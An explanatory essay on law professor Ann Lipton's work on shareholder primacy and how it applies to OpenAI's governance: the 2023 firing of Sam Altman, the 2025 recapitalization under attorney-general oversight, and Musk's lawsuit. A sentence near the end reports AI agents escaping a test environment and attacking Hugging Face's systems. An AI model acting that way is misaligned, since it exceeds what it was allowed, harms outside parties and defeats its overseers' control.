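# Ann M. Lipton on OpenAI's board crisis and the corporate law of AI companies

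## Who is Ann Lipton, and what does she argue about whom corporations serve?

Ann M. Lipton is an American law professor who studies corporate governance, which covers who controls companies, what directors owe investors, and how corporations affect everyone else. For most of its history, the field had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. That changed in November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back in the job within days. The episode raised the question of whether directors can put a mission ahead of their investors' money, and whether they will if they can. Corporate lawyers have argued about versions of this question for more than a century, and Lipton had been writing about it for years before the OpenAI crisis.

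Lipton graduated from Harvard Law School in 2000, then clerked for Judge Edward Becker on a federal appeals court and for Justice David Souter on the US Supreme Court. According to her curriculum vitae at Tulane Law School, she spent most of the next eleven years working on securities and corporate litigation at New York firms, with a period in 2006 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. At the firms she represented plaintiffs, who in this area are usually shareholders suing a company or its directors. After two years as a visiting professor at Duke, she taught at Tulane from 2015, and in 2025 she moved to the University of Colorado as Laurence W. DeMuth Chair of Business Law. She posts regularly on the Business Law Prof Blog. In Colorado Law's interview *Getting to Know Professor Ann Lipton*, she described a "pet project", a podcast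 called *Shareholder Primacy* with Michael Levin, an activist investor (someone who buys a stake in a company in order to press for changes). She does not champion the doctrine of shareholder primacy, despite the podcast's title and her years of suing on shareholders' behalf.

### What directors owe, and who makes them pay it

Directors owe a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and for the people whose interests it serves. The question of corporate purpose is who those people are. The standard American answer is shareholder primacy, the view that directors should run the company for the benefit of its shareholders. Most lawyers take that to mean making shareholders as much money as possible over the long term.

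Law schools teach the point with *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford had cancelled a dividend and testified that he wanted to put the money back into the business and spread its benefits to his workers. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. It ordered the company to pay the dividend, though it let Ford go ahead with his expansion plans. Half a century later, a shareholder sued Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, for refusing to install lights for night games. Much like Ford, Wrigley had given a reason other than profit, the good of the neighborhood. As Lipton (2024) recounts in *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, the Illinois court would not take him at his word. It invented plausible profit-seeking reasons for his decision and dismissed the case.

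Wrigley's case is the better guide to what courts do now. Under the business judgment rule, they do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest, because a judge can't easily tell a strategy that failed, or hasn't made money yet, from one that was never meant to make money. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, therefore has two standards. Directors must always do what is best for the corporation and its stockholders (the standard of conduct), but courts closely examine the substance of a decision only in extreme cases, mainly where there is a serious risk of self-dealing (the standard of review). A board that turned down a lucrative contract because it thought the product dangerous would probably be safe in court, especially if it mentioned the company's reputation.

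In Lipton's view, shareholders themselves hold boards to serving their interests, because they elect the directors and can replace them. She agrees that the formal duty of a solvent Delaware public company is to maximize shareholder wealth, but thinks this duty explains little about how boards behave. About thirty other states have statutes that let directors weigh the interests of employees or communities, but managers there have little more freedom than managers elsewhere, because the same investors are watching them. In a more recent podcast conversation, which the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) summarizes in *Corporate Governing and the Role of Shareholder Primacy with Ann Lipton*, she also points to executive pay tied to the stock price, the prestige that comes with a rising price, and above all directors' sincere belief that increasing wealth is their job.

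### Whose idea was profit?

Lipton's 2019 article is about how the law differs from what one might expect "shareholder primacy" to mean. If shareholders have the power, the term might suggest that companies do what shareholders want. The article opens with a case.

In 2013 an activist fund, Potomac Capital Partners, bought stock in PLX Technology and urged the company to find a buyer. The board resisted and offered a plan for long-term improvement. Holders of 70% of the stock voted for Potomac's board candidates, though Potomac itself held only 9.4%. One of those candidates, Eric Singer, took over the sale process and secured a deal at $6.50 a share, and dissenting shareholders sued. In 2018 a Delaware judge found that Singer had breached his duties, reasoning that a fund seeking quick profits had different interests from the stockholders as a whole. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About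 Shareholder Primacy* (2019), Lipton calls this curious, because a convincing majority of the stockholders had chosen the quick sale.

So the judge was protecting a shareholder who existed mainly in theory. Some real shareholders need cash soon, and others will give up part of their return for ethical reasons. A fund that owns both the buyer and the target in a merger may be content with a low price, and a union pension fund may prefer high wages to a higher share price. These differences mattered little when shareholders were scattered individuals who rarely spoke up. By the time of the article, institutions held 70 to 80% of the stock in the thousand largest US companies, and their preferences were obvious.

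Defenders of the profit rule answer with what they call the hypothetical bargain. They argue that investors can't write out every duty of a director in advance. Because investors are entitled only to what remains after everyone else has been paid, they wouldn't invest without a promise that directors will pursue their wealth. The law supplies the term they would have insisted on. Lipton replies that other hypothetical bargains are at least as plausible. Most investors are, directly or through funds, workers saving for retirement. They breathe the air and depend on wages, and they may foresee that rich companies will lobby against the laws meant to protect them. Such people might well prefer managers to share some of the surplus. As evidence, she points to labor funds that have refused to invest with private equity firms hostile to union jobs or pensions, and to firms that gave way. This shows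 that some investors strike such bargains when they can, but not that most would. Lipton herself notes that private equity funds have limited lives, which changes what their investors need to bargain for.

But her conclusion doesn't depend on winning that exchange. Long-term wealth maximization needs no further defense if shareholders chose it. If the state chose it, the state may have had good reasons, but it has to give them, and it could have chosen something else. She objects to the state passing off its own policy as a private agreement.

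Lipton acknowledges that letting real shareholders decide also creates problems. A controlling owner could vote to drain the company at everyone else's expense. The obvious safeguard is a vote of the disinterested shareholders, but it can be hard to tell who they are. When Tesla bought SolarCity, in which Elon Musk was also involved, the defendants relied on the approval of Tesla's shareholders. The plaintiffs pointed out that many of those shareholders also owned SolarCity stock and would gain if Tesla overpaid. The court avoided deciding whether those shareholders counted as disinterested. Lipton has no solution beyond a guarded hope that bargaining among large institutions may turn out tolerably well.

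### A doctrine that depends on everyone else

In *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (2025), Lipton argues that shareholder primacy prevailed because it made corporate power acceptable. A few unelected people direct enormous resources, so the public has to believe that something constrains them and that the constraint does some good. After the Second World War, the public trusted the skill and character of managers to provide that constraint. Business scandals in the 1960s and 1970s eroded that trust, and shareholder returns took its place as a single number that managers couldn't fudge by appealing to their own idea of the social good.

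The number doesn't measure pollution or unsafe products. Protection against those is supposed to come from outside the company. Regulators fine lawbreakers, customers stop buying, and employees leave, which makes antisocial conduct unprofitable. The arrangement suits Delaware, which is home to 0.3% of Americans and writes corporate law for much of the country. As long as maximizing wealth counts as a neutral economic goal, its judges can say that they make no social policy. Some of them have written that employees and other groups matter only as means to stockholder wealth. Lipton generously reads this as "something like a cry for help," an admission that corporate law can't control corporations and that somebody else must.

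That leaves enforcement to outsiders, who can only punish conduct they know about, so Lipton's work on disclosure matters here. Lipton (2019), in *Not Everything is About Investors*, observes that only the securities laws make companies publish a general picture of their operations. Congress and the SEC designed those disclosures for investors, but regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long relied on them too. Lawmakers then made it easier to raise money without triggering the reporting rules, so companies could grow enormous while the public learned very little about them. Large investors kept an informational advantage, which they could use to influence managers in their favor. She recommends that the law openly recognize the non-investors who rely on disclosures, and she discusses how a system built for them might work. Reformers sought something similar in the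 Progressive Era and again in the 1970s, but both efforts ended in disclosure for investors, on the theory that investors would stand in for society.

In 2025, Lipton told Colorado Law that she was researching whether securities law, especially the rules for mutual funds and private equity funds, inadvertently encourages investors to seek out companies with antisocial business models. She gave no findings. If the law does have this effect, it would be awkward for the theory, because the investors who are meant to discipline managers would be rewarding conduct that outside regulation is meant to make unprofitable.

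Lipton also worries that boards now feel so secure politically that they see no need to justify their power. In the ECGI conversation, she discusses *Tornetta v. Musk*, the challenge to Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. She thinks the trial judge got the law right in ruling against Musk in 2024. But Tesla's board had barely pretended to follow the procedures that Delaware expects for such deals, and Tesla's shareholders had done very well anyway, so the procedures began to seem like empty formalities. Delaware's legislature soon made them much easier to satisfy.

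### The case for shareholder value

Lipton's 2024 essay reviews *The Profit Motive*, by Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA. His best argument, an old one, is that one can at least check whether managers maximized shareholder wealth, whereas almost any decision will pass if their job is to balance the interests of workers, customers, neighbors and investors. Managers given that job end up spending other people's money on their own preferences. Drawing on the legal scholar Robert Miller, Bainbridge adds that contracts and statutes already guarantee minimum protections to everyone except shareholders, so any further balancing can only leave shareholders worse off, and they may stop investing.

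Lipton concedes much of Bainbridge's argument. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, promised to deliver value to all of its members' stakeholders. Six days later it explained that it had not meant to repudiate shareholders' interests. Lipton agrees with Bainbridge that such promises aren't binding. She is less persuaded that shareholders are vulnerable, pointing out that they include BlackRock and have their own statutes and favorable tax treatment.

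Lipton's main complaint is that Bainbridge argues against the wrong opponents. Many critics of shareholder primacy stopped relying on managers' goodwill some time ago. Some want investors to demand better conduct through ESG (environmental, social and governance) investing. Others want employees to have seats on the board. In either case, people other than managers make the choices and have votes to back them up. Bainbridge objects that a board full of rival groups would quarrel and slow down. Lipton answers that maybe it should, which is the most original idea in the essay. Companies pursue profit with a single-mindedness that few unions or consumer groups can match, and they carry it into politics. Early corporate law deliberately kept companies weak by limiting their lifespans and capital and requiring unanimous shareholder votes for mergers. Conflict in the boardroom might again limit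 their power to some extent.

It's a clever reversal, but friction would delay a safety recall as readily as a lobbying campaign. Lipton herself raises the related problem that new demands on the board may count only as much as the votes behind them, in which case powerful factions of shareholders would extract favors and the public would get nothing. None of this answers Bainbridge's question about who measures success, which is most serious for a board whose stated goal is as broad as the good of humanity.

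Lipton did not write these arguments with AI companies in mind. Neither the 2019 article on shareholder primacy nor the 2024 review mentions one, and her technology examples in the ECGI summary are Musk's pay and Meta's retreat from diversity commitments. The closest she comes is a footnote in the review on benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies organized to pursue social goals alongside profit. She remarks that they exist only if shareholders want them to. Several AI developers have since adopted or adapted this form. Her arguments are harder to apply to OpenAI in 2023, because its investors did not elect the nonprofit's board and could not vote it out. If her account of enforcement is right, the pressure on that board had to come from something other than investors' votes.

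## Why could OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman but not make the decision last?

OpenAI's investors had no vote over its board because of the capped-profit structure the company adopted in 2019. OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations, with the charitable purpose of developing AI technology that benefits the public. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never cover the cost of building advanced AI, so they set up businesses under the nonprofit to raise money from investors.

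### How the capped-profit structure worked

*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by the nonprofit and tax law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, describes a structure with the nonprofit and its board at the top. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC. Employees and outside investors held stakes in a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, which owned most of an operating company. Microsoft owned a minority of the operating company. Investors gained no control however much they bought of either business, because the management company ran both and answered to the nonprofit.

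Investors agreed to this in writing. The partnership agreement put the nonprofit's purposes ahead of profit. The operating company's agreement advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit would own any AGI that OpenAI built, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign of open letters against OpenAI's later restructuring.

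Investors also accepted a cap on their returns, reportedly 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. The economics podcast *Capitalisn't* explains in *Profit or Purpose?* that an investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million went to the nonprofit. But an investor whose $10 million has become $200 million is still $800 million short of the cap, and has as much reason as any ordinary shareholder to want more profit. The cap would send excess returns to the nonprofit if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, but it did little to weaken the profit motive before then.

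The nonprofit's directors were also unusually hard to remove. Under the bylaws, only directors could elect or remove directors, as Godoy (2023) reported in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*. Otherwise, only a judge or a state attorney general could force a change. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) points out that Delaware measures the duties of nonprofit directors by standards developed for business corporations, so OpenAI's directors could expect much the same deference as corporate directors under the business judgment rule. However, they owed their fiduciary duty to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, and had no obligation to earn investors a return.

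### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors fired Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said in their announcement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, had not known about the meeting. The four removed him as chair, and he quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard the news a minute before the public did, according to Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

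Negotiations over Altman's return began almost immediately. Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman, and Nadella said anyone else leaving OpenAI would also be welcome. By Monday, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

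On Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board, which MacLellan (2023) examined in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after an investigation that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarized as finding no wrongdoing anywhere. Investors still had no vote on the board.

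Early reports linked the firing to arguments inside the company about safety and the speed of product releases. The directors have put more weight on whether they could trust what Altman told them. In May 2024 Toner said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. A former director said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", in a statement that the advocacy group Public Citizen quoted to California's attorney general.

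In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). They were defending their own decision to fire him, but now they were under oath. The trial also made many private texts, emails and diary entries public (Northwestern University, 2026). It didn't settle whether the board had been right. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Murray and Andhov (2026) stress in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that it never ruled on his core claims.

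### Does Lipton's theory fit?

Lipton does not appear to have commented publicly on the firing, but it tests her view that shareholders' power influences directors more than directors' formal duties do. Her 2024 review of Bainbridge's book cites the online marketplace Etsy, which had a reputation for social responsibility until activist hedge funds targeted it.

OpenAI had removed the usual source of that pressure. If Lipton's theory is strictly about shareholders' votes, it fits OpenAI poorly, because shareholders couldn't vote out the directors, who lost anyway. The theory fits better if votes are only one kind of leverage, which seems the fairer reading because she also emphasizes pay and stock prices. But if any source of leverage counts, it is hard to think of a defeated board that would contradict the theory.

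Lipton also accepts Bainbridge's objection that nobody can measure directors' success in a system that relies on their goodwill. He was writing about ordinary companies, but the objection fits OpenAI's old board well. Its directors chose their own colleagues and successors. Under OpenAI's charter, their primary duty was to humanity, which could neither replace them nor demand an explanation. They offered the public only a vague sentence about candor, which gave outsiders little basis for defending the decision.

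The crisis at OpenAI also complicates Lipton's suggestion that employees on boards might usefully slow a company's pursuit of profit. The company's employees had no board seats, yet they intervened more forcefully than an employee director could. Many owned equity, and they sided with the investors. Employee directors would slow the pursuit of profit only if employees wanted something different from what shareholders want.

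### Was the board simply outmatched?

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz think the press should have focused on the charity rather than on Altman, who in their view mattered only insofar as he advanced its purposes. They say the directors were doing their duty if they fired him because they could no longer supervise him. They give little weight to the employees' letter, which "may have meant more" had the signers not stood to profit from a company worth $80 billion to $90 billion.

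The fullest version of this argument borrows from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments "amoral drift." Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to run the business in a dirtier, more profitable way. Most shareholders may prefer the clean company, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so nobody feels responsible and they sell. Managers who see this coming adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control. Hart and Zingales suggest several ways for a founder to prevent this, all of which take power from ordinary shareholders. One is to entrench a board like that of a charitable foundation.

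According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, OpenAI had defended itself against the wrong people. Startups can rarely afford to pay scarce talent and suppliers entirely in cash, so they pay partly in equity. The chapter calls the recipients "superstakeholders" if they have a huge interest in future profits and the company can't function without them. OpenAI's employees met both conditions, as did Microsoft, which supplied computing power as well as capital. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

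A sale of employees' shares that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the firing, some outside investors were backing out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered marking the company's equity down to zero. Microsoft's stock fell on the news. On this account, the board had weakened its shareholders, but its employees and main supplier had the same interests as the shareholders and far more leverage.

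The chapter describes its account of the board's defeat as speculation, and equity may not have been necessary for a revolt. The chapter also says that people who live on a salary prefer a stable employer. An unexplained firing that threatened to destroy the company made their jobs very unstable, so employees with no equity might have signed the letter too. Others may have admired Altman or thought the directors were wrong. All these motives favored signing, so their effects can't be separated, but with this much money at stake, equity probably mattered. "Drift" is also an odd word for a reversal that took less than a week, since the directors who fired Altman hadn't drifted. The term better describes their replacement by people drawn mostly from the upper ranks of government and the technology industry.

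If equity was the problem, changing how employees are paid might help. One option in the chapter is to give them more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it doesn't. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and a serious danger might take longer to appear. Someone must also judge whether the company met the goals, and a board that has itself drifted from its mission is a bad choice. Another option is to pay employees in cash raised through unusual bonds that the company needn't repay if it keeps its social promises. Few investors would buy them on the scale that AI companies need.

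### Or did it govern badly?

In *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, two lawyers and a governance scholar (Peregrine, Louthian and Elson, 2024) agree that the board had the authority to fire Altman. A chief executive is the board's delegate, and serious doubts about his candor could be grounds for dismissal. They are more critical of what happened next. They write that directors should have the courage to reverse a decision based on bad information, but that a board that reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure nearly always loses credibility. They also suspect that several groups around OpenAI had never properly understood how much authority the nonprofit had. They compare the employees' revolt to informal unionization and think it could embolden workers elsewhere.

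They stop short of calling the directors incompetent. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, came closer in *OpenAI and the Value of Governance* (2023). The piece, written during the crisis, describes the harm that a board without a broad range of relevant experience can do to a company's finances and relationships. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, instead object to the whole arrangement, in which a company raises money from profit-seeking investors and then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much of the profit to give up. Lipton commented on a draft of their paper, but that doesn't mean she agrees with it.

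The directors arguably prepared badly. They had no detailed explanation for employees, and their first interim chief executive was soon trying to bring Altman back. People familiar with their thinking later said that senior leaders at OpenAI had informed the decision, so the directors expected more internal support than they got. Secrecy may have seemed necessary, since any warning would have given Altman time to organize. But it also meant employees had to decide whether to trust an accusation without details over a leader they knew.

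Better preparation might have won over some of the employees, but once Microsoft had offered them all jobs, the directors had very little to bargain with. They could legally have refused to leave, and the new board took over only because they agreed. But if they had refused, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while the former staff continued their work at Microsoft without a charity overseeing them. The board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter", Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's business school, told Confino.

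Peregrine, Louthian and Elson leave open whether destroying the company could have been consistent with the board's mission. It might have been, if a collapse would have stopped work that the directors considered dangerous. But Microsoft was ready to hire everyone, so a collapse would mostly have moved the work to a company where the directors had no authority. Toner and McCauley later wrote, in an article quoted by Time, that self-regulation by AI companies will be unenforceable without outside oversight, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

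## Who can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose?

Toner and McCauley wanted outside oversight of AI companies, and OpenAI already had some because it was a charity. Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company for betraying them, but a charity has no shareholders. It exists for the public, and courts could hardly hear a claim from everyone who disliked one of its decisions. State law therefore leaves most enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by the state's voters, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

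OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, which issued its charter, and California, where it operates. They are Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Public Citizen reminded Bonta that he could sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes, and has also pointed out that Delaware's attorney general can seek to revoke a corporation's charter. Neither remedy is realistic for a company as large as OpenAI, but a threat can be enough to bring about change. In 2016 the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey agreed to replace some board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged its spending. Godoy reported that example during the 2023 crisis and quoted the law professor Darryll Jones, who said scholars find nonprofit enforcement "severely lacking", but that most nonprofits police themselves fairly well because a scandal would put off donors. OpenAI no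 longer relied on donations, so it had less reason to worry about losing donors.

Any comments Lipton has made on OpenAI's conversion, the attorneys general, or Musk's bid and lawsuit are hard to find, so there are no predictions of hers to check. But the events are relevant to her broader argument that corporate law can't restrain companies, so outsiders have to, and that outsiders need information to do it.

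### Could money replace control?

In December 2024 OpenAI said it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares and concentrate on making grants. Jennings had opened a review on October 9 in response to news of the plan.

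As ProMarket explained, a charity needs a court's permission to change the purpose of assets it already holds, and the attorney general must take part in the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) objected that a nonprofit may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions, which OpenAI probably didn't meet.

OpenAI's opponents disagreed about the remedy. Some would have let OpenAI leave the charitable sector if it paid full value for its charitable assets. They looked to the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers across the country became for-profit companies and California's regulators insisted that the full value of the charitable assets go to new, independent foundations. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked for the same treatment of OpenAI's assets, and Public Citizen also wanted the money to go to a charity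 entirely separate from OpenAI.

In April 2025, legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees sent both attorneys general an open letter, Not for Private Gain, opposing the transfer of control itself. The signers pointed out that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only a means to that. If the nonprofit's main job was to control how OpenAI develops AI, no sum of money would let it do that job after giving up control. A rich foundation could fund a lot of medical research, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model.

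That seems to me the stronger argument, though the stated purpose is broad enough to leave room for the other side.

The founding document does not mention control, and a well-funded charity could also help spread the benefits of AGI. In a letter to Bonta answering a petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) said that it was complying with the law and that many of its opponents' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

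### What Musk's bid did to the price

If OpenAI was going to pay its nonprofit for control, someone had to value that control. On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for it. Jill Horwitz told Fortune (2025) that nobody can buy a nonprofit, but a nonprofit can sell its assets. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to both attorneys general that if the board was intent on making OpenAI a for-profit company, the charity had to be "fairly compensated" for what it was losing.

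Musk's bid put OpenAI's directors in an awkward position. They had planned to compensate the nonprofit with shares, and regulators were going to ask whether it was getting enough. Business Standard reported that Musk may have raised the minimum the nonprofit would have to receive. OpenAI was then discussing a funding round with the Japanese investor SoftBank at a valuation of up to $300 billion, and Musk's offer was almost a third of that. If the directors had accepted much less for the nonprofit from OpenAI's own business, they would have had to explain why.

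OpenAI's board didn't have to accept Musk's bid, and Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School thought it was on "perfectly solid footing" to refuse. The offer was also not a reliable guide to the market price, since Musk was suing OpenAI and ran a competitor. *Elon Musk says he'll withdraw his $97 billion bid* (Botros, 2025) reported that later that week he offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion. The bid became much less relevant once OpenAI decided to leave the nonprofit in control, because Musk's price had included control. The nonprofit ended up with about 26% of the company, and there is no good evidence that it would have received less without him.

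### The reversal and the October deal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. Jennings's office attributes this to "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Open letters, Musk's lawsuit and bad publicity also put pressure on OpenAI to keep nonprofit control, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. But only the attorneys general could credibly threaten to block the deal on the public's behalf.

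In *Emergency pod: Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer involved in the Not for Private Gain campaign, warned that the new plan would take the attorneys general "out of their oversight position" and replace them with shareholders who might have no power. He was concerned that the business would be a PBC with ordinary investors, and that a nonprofit can control such a company on paper without being able to direct it toward a charitable purpose.

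The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating such details. Jennings issued a statement of no objection on October 28, the day OpenAI announced the recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed a day earlier, sets out Bonta's terms.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares. It must supply the Foundation with research, technology and staff time free of charge, within reason, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two about what is reasonable.

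On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the balancing that PBC law normally requires. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and has access to the same information as its directors.

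OpenAI also agreed to continued oversight. It must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation has to give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, or a move out of California. He can hire experts to review any of these steps at the Foundation's expense. Disputes over the memorandum go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

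In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Whitmer considered the result a significant win compared with the "flagrant misappropriation" OpenAI had first proposed. But he also thought the public had suffered a "poignant loss", because the nonprofit no longer had exclusive control over AGI.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The most obvious weakness is that the Foundation's directors are mostly the people they are supposed to supervise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the deal, counts only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't also sit on the PBC's board: Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second such director. Two finance executives who had joined in July sit on both boards. If the Foundation wanted to use its greatest power, removing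 the PBC's directors, nine of its eleven directors would be voting on their own jobs.

There is a reasonable case for some overlap, since directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing. The directors of 2023 said they often didn't. Under the old structure, a single board also oversaw both the charity and the business, but it had no duties to a PBC's shareholders. The attorneys general's answer was annual training, provided partly by the PBC's own compliance chief, to remind directors who serve on both boards that their duties are to the mission.

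The safety rule also has a gap, because the memorandum doesn't define a safety and security issue. A decision to halt a dangerous model is clearly one. Decisions about how fast to expand or what laws to lobby for could affect humanity just as much, but directors could treat these as business questions and weigh shareholders' interests. According to the Report Card, Not for Private Gain has also questioned how much a handful of part-time directors can do on the safety committee.

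The deal also does not guarantee that the Foundation will stay in control, because its board may give up the Class N shares. Bonta would presumably get his 21 days' notice, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court and rely on his general powers over charities. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned for California to intervene, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board through Class N. She wants the SEC to look into this before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Selling the stake might help the mission, though, because the Foundation would then have less to lose by halting a profitable product.

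Other critics think the Foundation was badly underpaid for its claim on profits above investors' caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion. These figures depend heavily on how likely one thinks OpenAI is to make enormous profits. Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, and Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

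An early test of the attorneys general's oversight came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office has announced an investigation. The investigation will provide better evidence of how well the October deal works than scheduled meetings will, particularly if it reveals what the safety committee knew.

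### Can a donor sue instead?

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose himself, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. The difficulty was standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because donors usually can't control a charity after giving it money. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, speaking to Fortune (2025), compared donors to parents, who can't decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

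A donor has a better case if the gift created a charitable trust, meaning that the recipient accepted binding terms on how the money would be used. In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case, treated this as the central question. Musk had no standing without a trust, but if one existed, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" toward him. Musk later argued that California law also let him sue because OpenAI had solicited his donations. OpenAI replied that the provisions he cited had created no trust, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

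There may be another way into court. In *Emergency pod: Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, Rose Chan Loui said that if a judge thought an attorney general was failing to act for political reasons, the judge could appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public. The case would then not depend on a donor who is also a competitor.

Musk's complaint originally contained 26 claims. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers allowed several to proceed, including fraud and breach of charitable trust (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward*, 2026). Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial in April. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust, the for-profit structure unwound, and Altman removed from the board.

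The law professor Samuel Brunson had told Fortune (2026) that he doubted Musk's case. Nonprofits may own profitable businesses as long as they don't distribute the profits to shareholders, and OpenAI's nonprofit still existed. He found it hard to see how anyone had defrauded Musk without explicitly promising never to create a for-profit subsidiary.

The verdict left that argument untested because the jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The unanimous finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the case, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim for breach of trust.

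Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle there, because when he should have sued is largely a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen, and DW quoted the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. The deadline was also more than a technicality, since investors and employees had spent years relying on the structure he wanted to undo. Still, deadlines create a problem for donors when a charity changes in stages. A donor who sued over the 2019 subsidiary would have faced Brunson's objection, while one who waited until the nonprofit was about to lose control risked being too late.

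The dismissal leaves the October 2025 structure in place unless the appeal succeeds. It doesn't settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust or what an attorney general could do with the same evidence. Bonta expressly reserved his rights in the memorandum.

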